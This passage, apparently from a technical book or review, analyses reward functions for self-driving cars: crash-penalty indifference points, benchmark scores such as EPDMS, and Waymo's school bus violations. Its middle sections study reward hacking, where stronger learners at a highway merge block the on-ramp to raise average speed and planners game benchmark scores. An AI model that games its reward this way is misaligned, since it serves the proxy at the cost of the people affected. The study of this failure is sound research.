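A function can rank a certain crash below parking and still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues used a standard idea from utility theory. Suppose a car that sets off arrives with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway. The indifference point is the value of $p$ at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected score:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

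Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

At that point the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for every crash, and the crash itself adds half a trip. If a full trip has length $L$, the distance driven per crash is

$$D = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right)L.$$

If a reward function gives a car 100 for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, then $p = 50/150$, or one third, and $D = (0.5 + 0.5) \times 10 = 10$ km. Driving therefore scores better than parking as long as the car averages more than 10 km between crashes.

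With parking at zero, $p/(1-p)$ is just the crash penalty $C$ divided by the success score $S$, so the penalty needed for a given $D$ is

$$C = S\left(\frac{D}{L} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

An operator who wants at least 500,000 km per crash needs a crash penalty of $C = 100 \times 49{,}999.5$, or about 5 million. Few people tuning weights by eye would choose a penalty about 50,000 times the reward for a successful trip.

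Two of the nine audited functions had an indifference point that could be calculated. The function from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, subtracts $1000(v^2 + 0.5)$ for a collision at $v$ metres per second. Its indifference point on a 40-metre route is $p = 0.9617$, or about one crash every 1.02 km. The other function, for crossing junctions with a blocked view, subtracts 10 points for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. Its indifference point is $p = 0.8349$, or one crash in every six crossings, which is equivalent to one every 0.11 km.

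For comparison, the audit estimated how far American drivers travel between police-reported collisions. Its most reckless category was drunk 16- and 17-year-olds, whose crash risk it put at 37 times that of sober drivers of the same age. All nine reward functions set a lower safety standard than even those drunk teenagers meet. Under the strictest, LeTS-Drive's, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they do would still be acceptable. The comparison is rough, because a simulated scrape at walking pace counts as a collision but would seldom be reported to the police. That difference cannot plausibly explain a factor of 2,000.

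An indifference point does not predict how often a trained car will crash. In the 10 km example, a crash scores 150 points less than arriving, so a well-trained car avoids every crash it can avoid by giving up little reward. The low penalty matters when avoiding a crash means giving up more. The car would accept an extra 1 percent chance of crashing for any gain worth more than 1.5 points.

### The defence of low crash penalties

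Researchers have a practical reason for choosing small crash penalties. Suppose a car that is still learning crashes on half its trips. With a penalty of 50, driving still earns an average of 25 points a trip, so the car keeps driving and improves. With a penalty of 5 million, it loses an average of about 2.5 million points a trip, so the best policy is to stay parked. Once the car learns that policy, it gets no more practice.

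Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but object to solving it by changing the true reward. The penalty that keeps a learner moving depends on how well it already drives, so it would have to rise as the car improves, but a crash does the same harm throughout. They suggest either starting from a policy that can already drive, or setting the true penalty first and then giving it a small weight that rises to full value by the end of training. Once the full penalty applies, the car is optimising the intended objective.

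The audit makes a convincing argument about what a reward function is for, but it doesn't show that the approach works and leaves a demonstration to future research. Raising a penalty from 50 to 5 million may also make learning harder, because the algorithm has to estimate values on very different scales. Some of the audited teams may never have meant their reward functions as a standard for real roads. If so, those teams had no written standard for real roads, and readers could not tell which numbers were training aids.

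Developers do now change rewards during training, though not always in the direction the audit recommends. In *CORAL* (2026), a system for urban driving by lidar, the bonus for reaching the goal is

$$R_{\text{goal}} = 100 \times \max(0.75,\ d_0/25) \times (1 + 0.4k),$$

where $d_0$ is the length of the route and $k$ is the stage of training. The crash penalty is one of the constants the developers set by hand. If it stays fixed while the bonus grows, the ratio $C/S$ falls and the function becomes more tolerant of crashes as the car gets better.

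### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the car drove.

Weights found this way suit the learning algorithm, roads and length of training that the team happened to use. The final training run is often longer than the trial runs, so it optimises the reward function more strongly than the runs in which the designers checked it. The weights also bias comparisons between learning algorithms towards the one the team used for tuning. Still, the process catches gross errors. The audit found no cars driving in circles, probably because a designer who saw one would have changed the reward.

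Knox and colleagues defend trial and error in two cases. A team may tune shaping rewards freely if it keeps them separate from the true reward. It may also change the true reward when watching a car shows that the team's idea of good driving was mistaken, for instance because nobody had considered how a late stop feels to a passenger. They object to changing the reward only because the car fails to learn.

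Using fewer reward terms can reduce tuning. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* uses a simple reward that leaves out comfort and lane position. The car considers these later, when it scores possible manoeuvres before choosing one.

### Progress, legality and comfort

After criticising other people's reward functions, Knox and colleagues tried to write three attributes of their own but finished none of them.

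The researchers began by measuring progress as the fraction of the route completed. By this measure, a taxi service that always drops its riders exactly halfway scores 0.5 on average, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. The researchers would much rather have the second for their own commutes. The value of being dropped somewhere depends on what the rider wants to do there. A passenger on the way to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or just a snack, and the car seldom has that information.

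Legal penalties have no common unit, and they leave out the harm a violation does to other people. If the designer adds that harm, the collision term may already count some of it. Someone would also have to encode the traffic law of every region the car drives in.

Surveys about comfort after every trip are a nuisance, and people report their own experience unreliably. Whether a rider books the same service again may be better evidence of comfort, but it takes longer to find out and also depends on price and waiting time.

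Even if a reward function has three good attributes, adding them up might be wrong. If success means arriving without a collision, no amount of progress toward the destination should make up for a collision.

### Pricing outcomes in money

Knox and colleagues' most concrete proposal is to express every attribute in money, so that the terms can be added without separate weights. The utility of a trip would be the change it causes in expected net profit, summed over everybody it affects. Governments already put a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death, using the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation set at $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving system that had used money as its objective.

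Converting a reward function's weights into money makes bad weights easier to spot. The running example in the first section gave the car 1 point per metre and took away 10,000 for a collision. If the collision is fatal and costs $11.6 million, the government's figure, each metre of progress is worth $1,160 under those weights. If a rider would instead pay 10 cents to be dropped ten metres closer to the door, a car that used the government's figure would edge through the crowd only if the risk of killing somebody were below one in 116 million, whereas the original weights allowed a one-in-a-thousand risk of hitting somebody.

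However, there are good objections to using the value of a statistical life here. It is based largely on what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, or accept as payment to bear them. The pedestrian in the crowd has accepted nothing and gets none of the benefit. A total summed over everybody leaves this out, because a ten-cent benefit to the rider cancels ten cents' worth of added danger to a stranger.

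Willingness to pay also rises with income. Assigning the same value to every death avoids that problem for deaths, but prices for time, noise and comfort could still lead a car to treat people in rich neighbourhoods more carefully. Putting a price on breaking rules causes another problem. If running a red light has a price, the car will run one whenever the time saved is worth more, but traffic lights work because drivers do not make that calculation.

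For these reasons, money seems more useful for auditing a set of weights than for replacing it. Designers could convert their weights into dollars, look for figures they would be embarrassed to defend, and keep bystander protection and the main traffic rules as constraints. Learning the weights from people's choices avoids setting prices by hand, but designers would still have to check the learned weights.

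### Reward functions published in 2026

Shaping is still common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, which covers about 100 papers that used CARLA, found that collision penalties, speed and distance from the lane centre were among the most frequent reward terms. Distance from the lane centre would count as shaping in the audit because it is a hint about how to drive.

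Several recent papers give enough numbers to repeat the comparison between crashing and parking. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) awards 1 point per unit of distance along the lane, presumably a metre, and deducts 40 for a crash. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* awards 1 point on arrival, with collision penalties that grow with speed. Sisask and colleagues award 0.25 points for each of up to eight waypoints.

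The table assumes a crash at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), a 200-metre trip for the first function and eight waypoints for the last. It omits small terms. A parked car scores about zero under all four functions. The last column gives the share of trips that could end in a crash at the halfway point before parking would score higher than driving.

| Reward function | Crash penalty at speed $v$ | Crash halfway | Successful trip | Tolerated share of crashes |
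|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 40 | +60 | 200 plus an arrival bonus | All trips |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, simple | 0.5 + 0.1$v$ | −1.5 | 1 | 2 in 5 |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, complex | 3.0 + 0.1$v$ | −4 | 1 | 1 in 5 |
| Sisask and colleagues | 1 + 0.1$v$ | −1 | 2 | 2 in 3 |

The function from Li and colleagues gives a car that crashes after more than about 40 metres a higher score than a parked car. The other functions rank these two outcomes correctly but allow crash rates that no operator would accept. Sisask and colleagues did this partly on purpose. In training, they gave each simulated driver a random penalty between zero and the value in the table so that the traffic would include reckless drivers. They used the full penalty in testing.

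All four functions end the trip at a collision, except that the Tartu simulator lets drivers with a low penalty continue. Ending the trip deters a car that is driving well from crashing, because it would lose all later reward. It doesn't make crashing worse than parking, because a parked car has no later reward to lose.

Cars trained on such rewards can nevertheless drive safely, at least in simulation. Sisask and colleagues modelled their reward on that of Gigaflow, an earlier system, and cite its result of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car collided or left the road. The cars in that test drove among copies of themselves, where careful driving probably slowed them little. The result is good evidence that a lenient reward need not produce a dangerous car, but weaker evidence about safety on streets where other people behave differently.

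Other designs multiply terms instead of adding them. In *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) describe one such planner, which they tested on real trucks. At each step its reward is progress multiplied by factors for speed, lane position, time to collision and other qualities, minus penalties for near-critical situations. Most factors range from 0.1 to 1, so the planner gets less reward for a badly driven metre than for a well-driven one, but usually still gets some. The planner works in stretches of 3.2 seconds. A collision replaces the whole reward for its stretch with −5 and cuts off all later reward.

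Within a single stretch, standing still scores higher than crashing, but over a longer trip the order can reverse. If progress at the speed limit earns 1 point per step, as the scaling suggests, a clean stretch is worth up to 27.5 points after discounting. A truck that drove one clean stretch and crashed in the next could score about 24, while a parked truck would score 0. The reward is only part of this planner's objective, because Selim and colleagues also penalise manoeuvres that differ too much from recorded human driving.

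The benchmark score in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* makes greater use of multiplication. A car scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Only successful trips earn points for comfort and lane position, so comfort can't make up for a crash. But a car that waits safely and never arrives also scores zero, so the indifference point is $p = 0$, and setting off has a higher expected score than waiting if there is any chance of arriving.

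In the published results for 1,000 difficult scenarios with recorded traffic, a cautious rule-based planner caused a collision in 3.1 percent and reached its goal in 21.2 percent. A learned policy caused a collision in 21.2 percent and reached its goal in 63.7 percent. The benchmark gave the cautious planner 20.6 points and the learned policy 38.8. The recorded vehicles could not brake to avoid a collision, so real drivers would have prevented some of these crashes, and a planner that rarely reaches its goal is not very useful either. But the score penalizes a crash no more than a failure to arrive, so it cannot be used to weigh the added collisions against the added arrivals.

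## What stronger learners do with a flawed measure of good traffic

A flawed reward function may do little harm if the learner never finds the flaw. In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested what happens as the learner gets better. They wrote flawed rewards for several simulated tasks, trained learners of different abilities on them, and tracked both the reward and the result they wanted. One task was to control automated cars at a highway merge.

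The worry behind the experiment is known as Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) states that when a measure becomes a target, it "stops being a good measure". It models a reward as a mixture of true quality and some irrelevant feature that also earns points. Picking the highest-scoring behaviour then also selects for the irrelevant feature, and stronger selection makes this worse.

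### The highway merge

In the simulation, cars from an on-ramp join a busy highway. Most of them follow a standard model of human driving, in which each car goes as fast as it can without getting too close to the car in front. The learner sets the acceleration of the automated cars. The researchers wanted a short average commute, but as a proxy they rewarded the cars' average speed, which at first seems like the same goal.

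Smaller neural networks learned to merge onto the highway, but larger ones learned to stop an automated car on the ramp, which kept the cars behind it off the highway. Traffic already on the highway then flowed freely and the average speed rose, while the people on the ramp remained stuck.

A hypothetical example shows how average speed can improve while average travel time gets worse. Suppose 36 cars are on the highway and 4 are on the ramp, each with a kilometre to go. If the 4 merge, all 40 cars travel at 20 metres per second and arrive in 50 seconds. If the 4 stay on the ramp, the other 36 travel at 25 metres per second and arrive in 40 seconds. The average speed rises from 20 to 22.5 metres per second, because the speed gained by the 36 outweighs the four zeros. But once the 4 have waited five minutes, the average travel time is at least 66 seconds, and it keeps rising as they wait because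 travel time has no upper limit, while a stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own small share.

This is a specification error under the test in the first section. The larger networks correctly optimised the objective they were given, and better perception or training would only have made them block the ramp more reliably.

Pan and his colleagues varied the learner's capability by changing the size of its network, the length of its training, how finely it could choose its actions, and how much noise there was in its observations. More capable learners often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, past a certain capability, the learner switched to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward fell sharply, as it did at the merge when larger networks began to block the ramp. An engineer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning.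 The researchers proposed looking for policies that behave abnormally, and offered a few simple detectors as a starting point.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe this study as the first peer-reviewed work they knew of that focused on the problem, and count reward hacking in five of its nine settings. The study's researchers built all nine proxies by hand to be flawed, so five in nine is weak evidence of how often an ordinary reward function goes wrong. Later work on driving benchmarks has found milder versions of the same effect, and some exceptions.

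### What happens to an attribute that nobody scores

The same thing can happen whenever two goals compete for one resource. For example, a car overtaking a cyclist might have 2 metres of spare road width to divide between the gap to oncoming traffic, $a$, and the gap to the cyclist, $b$. Both gaps matter equally, and each extra centimetre matters less as a gap widens, so we can write the true value as $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$. The designer was thinking about head-on crashes and scored only $\sqrt{a}$.

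| Gap to oncoming traffic (m) | Gap to cyclist (m) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 1.90 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.26 | 1.90 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The score rises with each row of the table. A weak learner that starts at the top row and stops at the second also raises the true value, because oncoming traffic gains more from the extra room than the cyclist loses. A stronger learner continues to the last row, where the vehicle touches the cyclist.

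*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version. It describes the world by $L$ attributes, and the true utility $U$ increases with each of them. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also increases with each attribute, prevents a robot from raising them all at once. The robot's proxy increases with every attribute it includes but omits at least one. The robot moves through possible states of the world until the proxy can go no higher.

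The theorem's main condition is that, for every level of utility $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact. Loosely, this means that if the robot changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns, as in the overtaking example, are enough to guarantee this under some technical assumptions. Now pick any level of utility, however low. If an omitted attribute has room to fall far enough, optimising the proxy will eventually bring the true utility down to that level or below. This is true of every incomplete proxy of this kind and every optimisation method.

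Driving meets some of these conditions. Objectives for cars omit attributes, such as the stop signs missing from the Tartu simulation, and road space and time are limited. Injury to a bystander can also outweigh any gain in progress, but the harm from one trip is finite, so "however low" does not literally apply.

Other conditions fit driving less well. The proof assumes that the robot can always gain more of a scored attribute by giving up some of an omitted one. But a car that hits something usually stops making progress, so even a score for progress alone discourages some crashes. The theorem also assumes that optimisation continues to the limit, whereas real training stops earlier and some planners choose from a fixed set of manoeuvres. The result is a good guide to the direction in which strong optimisation pushes an omitted attribute, but it doesn't show how far a particular car will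 push it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that a gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a true gain. A car cannot do this, because driving down a street changes the gaps around cyclists and the wait at the next junction. The second is for a person to keep revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. This works if the robot sacrifices omitted attributes only when it gains by doing so, and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Operators do update their software, but because injuries are rare, they may learn that an update was needed only after somebody is hurt.

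### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues ask whether any imperfect proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

At the highway merge, $\pi$ is joining the traffic and $\pi'$ is blocking the ramp.

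A proxy can leave something out and still be unhackable. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a higher score never means a dirtier house. If the reward covers only the attic, it becomes hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms.

Such safe omissions are fragile. If the robot may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rates every policy the same and so gives no guidance. This holds even among policies that nearly maximise the proxy. For a finite set of policies, some imperfect proxy is always safe to optimise. That is mildly encouraging for planners that choose from a fixed set of manoeuvres, but the theorem gives no reason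 to think that a hand-written score is one of the safe proxies.

The definition is strict, as the paper that introduced it acknowledges. One reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or no learner would find those policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. The proxy counts as hackable only if optimising it fully leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves. This is closer to what an operator needs to know, which is whether the new software drives worse than the software it replaces.

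### How a driving benchmark adds up its score

Many researchers now train driving systems directly on a benchmark score. A widely used one is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), from the second version of a benchmark called NAVSIM. A planner sees a recorded scene and proposes a path for the next four seconds, and the benchmark simulates a car following it. *Intend, Reflect, Refine* (2026) gives the formula:

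$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TLC \cdot \frac{5EP + 5TTC + 2LK + 2HC + 2EC}{16}.$$

The four factors in front of the average check for at-fault collisions ($NC$), leaving the drivable area ($DAC$), driving in the wrong direction ($DDC$) and running traffic lights ($TLC$). According to *PriorEye* (2026), each is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and $NC$ and $DDC$ can also be 0.5. The average covers progress ($EP$), time to collision ($TTC$), lane keeping ($LK$) and two measures of comfort ($HC$ and $EC$). The benchmark waives any check that the human driver in the recording failed.

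Multiplication prevents comfort from making up for a crash, but the score can still favor a high risk of one. Suppose a stationary car can wait or set off. Waiting earns nothing for progress and scores 11/16 if the car passes every other check. Setting off scores 1 if everything goes well and 0 if the car hits another road user. The audit's indifference point is therefore a 5/16, or about 31 percent, chance of a crash. Below that, setting off has the higher expected score.

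Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, used EPDMS to train ZTRS, a planner that picks from thousands of stored manoeuvres. To see what each part of the score contributed, they trained versions of the planner on only some of the terms and graded every version on the whole formula. In this comparison, "safety" includes lane keeping.

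| Terms in the reward | Collision check | Progress | Extended comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.6 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 83.8 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 84.1 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

The version trained on safety alone was slow and jerky, so much of the 13-point gain is probably worth having. But the score on the collision check fell from 98.6 to 97.8, equivalent to almost 100 more at-fault collisions over the benchmark's roughly 12,000 scenes. Some of the drop may be chance, and most of the other safety terms held steady or improved slightly. A reader who saw only the last column would conclude that the planner had improved in every way.

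### Why a high score proves little when it was also the reward

The choice of reward has a large effect on these results. In *HAD* (2026), one planner scored 62.6 on EPDMS after training on a distance-based reward and 87.8 after training on PDMS, the benchmark's original score. *SafeAlign-VLA* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) used PDMS both to choose the safe alternatives from which its planner learned to correct risky driving and to evaluate the finished planner. Using one score for both training and testing will neither discourage nor reveal any bad driving that the score misses.

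Testing a car on the reward it learned from shows only whether the learning worked. Most of the papers Knox and colleagues studied closely skipped this test. To find out whether the reward itself is good, designers also need a measure that wasn't used in training.

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applied such measures to published planners before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives four of them. Jitter is how much the planned heading wobbles, in radians.

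| Planner | PDMS | Lane keeping | Correct direction | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

PDMS has no term for lane keeping and gives driving direction a weight of zero. Zhu and colleagues shifted 42 planned paths sideways so that the car drove against traffic, while keeping the other scored qualities nearly the same. The altered paths went the wrong way for 8.8 metres on average, but the mean score changed by about 0.00002. EPDMS adds a direction check. When the team rescored the ReCogDrive-2B plans with EPDMS, the gain from reinforcement learning fell from 0.042 to 0.019.

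The wobble has a different cause. Before scoring a plan, the benchmark simulates a controller that steers the car along it and smooths out much of the motion. Zhu and colleagues removed at least 70 percent of the jitter from DiffusionDrive's plans on two sets of difficult scenes, and the average PDMS changed by less than 0.01. An erratic path therefore barely affects the learner's score, but a car with a different controller might follow that path more closely. In the team's closed-loop tests, where the planner replans as the car moves and the scene changes, changing how the simulator executed the plans could turn a gain from optimisation into a loss.

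NoRD improved on almost everything. It started from a low score, which left more room for real improvement, and it chooses from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving, which may have kept it from taking stranger paths. The table does not establish that the other three drove worse overall, since that depends on how a wobbly plan compares with the gains elsewhere. This evidence is weaker than that from the highway merge, where the researchers had defined the true objective and could measure its decline.

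### Checking the score against closed-loop driving and human judgement

*NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced PDMS, found that it tracked closed-loop driving results better than an older score did. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the newer version's two-stage test, found that the test correlated strongly with closed-loop results. But a correlation across one group of planners may not hold once developers start training planners on the score.

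ZTRS is a more direct test because it trained on EPDMS. It outscored a similar planner, which had learned from human driving, at all four difficulty levels in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that ZTRS had never trained in. The scores were 66.9 against 57.8 on easy scenes and 9.8 against 5.8 on extreme ones. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that ZTRS is not merely hacking its reward. The result is fair evidence that the skill carries over to a new setting, but HUGSIM's score combines route completion with checks for collisions, leaving the road, time to collision and comfort, all of which were also in the reward. It has no term for lane keeping, direction or traffic lights, so it could miss many of the faults a learner might have picked up.

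A closed-loop test can also be too easy. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports that simple lane following with a collision check scores almost perfectly on the most widely used test set of nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark. The paper also found that learned policies adapt to the traffic they train in. In difficult scenes, a policy trained among copies of itself scored 59.5 in traffic controlled by a policy of the same type and 48.5 among simulated cars that imitate recorded drivers. A rule-based planner, which had not trained in any traffic, scored 29.1 and 30.4 respectively. In randomly chosen scenes, both planners scored lower among the imitating cars, so the drop there may be due more to harder traffic than to adaptation.

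EPDMS agrees less well with human judgement. *DriveCritic* (2025) notes that trained human drivers lose points on it, especially for progress and lane keeping. The lane check fails a car that stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, which a careful driver may do to give an obstacle more room. A planner trained on the score could learn to leave obstacles less room.

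*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether the driving in short recorded clips was reasonable. Given one reasonable and one unreasonable clip, EPDMS scored the reasonable one higher about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The team deliberately collected clips in which human drivers scored badly, so EPDMS would probably do better on ordinary driving. But a good objective matters most for a planner in situations like the ones in these clips.

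The team's own system reached 79 percent. It uses rules from EPDMS, but a model that interprets images and text first decides which ones apply to the scene. The problem with EPDMS therefore seems to be more that it applies every rule everywhere than that it measures badly, although the new system also had the advantage of training on the same kind of human ratings. If engineers train planners on the new system's score, they will need to check the score again, because a planner might learn manoeuvres that the model misjudges.

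## Waymo's robotaxis, school buses and children, 2025–2026

Like EPDMS, the software in Waymo's robotaxis applied a sensible rule in situations where the rule did not fit. Its rule to keep out of the way of buses led some of the cars to drive past school buses while children were getting on or off.

### The violations, the recall and the query

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo's explanation that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, and that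 it drove slowly and kept a safe distance from the children. If so, this was partly a failure of perception, though a human driver who saw children getting off a school bus would hardly need to see the lights to know to wait.

Austin had more cases. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (2025) reports that cameras recorded 19 violations from 19 August, the first day of school, to 14 November. In one, a Waymo car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a school district letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

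On 20 November the school district, Austin ISD (2025), demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. According to Quartz, the district complained that five of the violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. Waymo installed the updates gradually between 5 and 17 November, so the cars involved may still have had the old software. This makes the five violations weaker evidence that the updates didn't work.

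Waymo refused to pause operations during those hours. "They did not agree with our risk assessment," the district's police chief says in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those hours and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, by which time it had updated all of them.

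The violations continued. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a school bus that had been signalling for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses* (2025). On 19 December, another drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to the bus, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Audacy reports another violation on 25 March, which the NTSB is investigating.

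Before the fix, the district counted about 1.5 violations a week. Over the next eight weeks it counted five more, or about 0.6 a week. School holidays explain some of that drop, but the fix probably helped.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall solved the problem, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the software fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), so the fix did not end the school bus violations. Whether it reduced their rate depends on how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it, and NHTSA marked even the total number of incidents as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. The query could lead NHTSA to demand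 another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging because the period includes the first months of a new school year. But it also includes a summer holiday, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records the car, reviews the video and issues the ticket.

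### Why the cars moved off again

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. In the logic of time from the first section, the rule for a car that has reached the bus is

$$\text{signals on} \Rightarrow (\text{car stopped}\ \ \mathcal{U}\ \ \text{signals off}),$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". A weaker instruction would be "yield, then make progress", which requires the car to stop and then allows it to go once its path is clear. That is the right instruction at a stop sign. At a school bus that signals for 60 seconds, a car could stop for 10 seconds, detect nobody in its path and drive on. It would have followed the weaker instruction perfectly and broken the law.

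Waymo gave a more specific explanation for why its cars moved in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed the software to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could therefore drive on to clear the road if the software classified it as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The feature already existed, but it caused trouble only after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions, and the software wrongly classified some cars as blocking a bus.

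There are good reasons for such a feature. An Austin police officer had to get into a driverless car that was obstructing the response to a shooting and drive it into a parking garage (Texas Tribune, 2026). A car that never gave way to an ambulance would also have a dangerous objective.

The immediate fault was in prediction. With perfect prediction, most of the cars would presumably have stayed where they were, because a bus that is loading children is not about to leave. But the objective was also at fault, because it let a guess about the bus driver's intentions override a legal duty to stay put. On a narrow street, a waiting car might really be in the bus's way, and it would then drive past the stop arm even with perfect prediction.

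Waymo changed the software's objective so that it no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a signalling school bus. The objective seems the right thing to change, because the software's predictions will sometimes be wrong whatever Waymo does. Formal rankings of traffic rules are one way to set such priorities before a car makes a mistake on the road.

This explanation covers only some of the violations. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, which leaves at least seven of Austin's first 19 cases unexplained. Blad reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, a count that starts three months before the software release Waymo blamed. The violations after November also need another explanation, unless the fix did not work as Waymo described. Investigators have published part of the explanation for one of these later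 violations.

### A remote assistant's wrong answer

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached an oncoming school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The robotaxi sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed the bus, and the assistant answered "No". The robotaxi and the car behind it then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

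In Tempe, a safety driver failed to correct the software's mistake, whereas in Austin the software had stopped the car lawfully and a remote assistant's one-word answer set it moving again. The BSI definition of remote assistance excludes driving, but that answer effectively decided whether the car would pass the bus. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote assistants.

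The assistant's mistake was a failure of supervision, but the software also accepted a single "No" as sufficient reason to go. Waymo says that its cars can reject a remote assistant's advice. To see when they should, let $p$ be the probability that the bus is signalling, $W$ the cost of waiting for a bus that isn't, and $V$ the cost of passing one that is. By the same reasoning as for Uber's false alarms, the car should wait whenever

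$$p > \frac{W}{W+V}.$$

If passing a signalling bus is 1,000 times as bad as a needless wait, the car should wait unless $p$ is below about 0.1 percent. Now suppose that the car is 90 percent sure the signals are on, and that assistants give the wrong answer 2 percent of the time. After a "No", the probability is

$$p = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.16.$$

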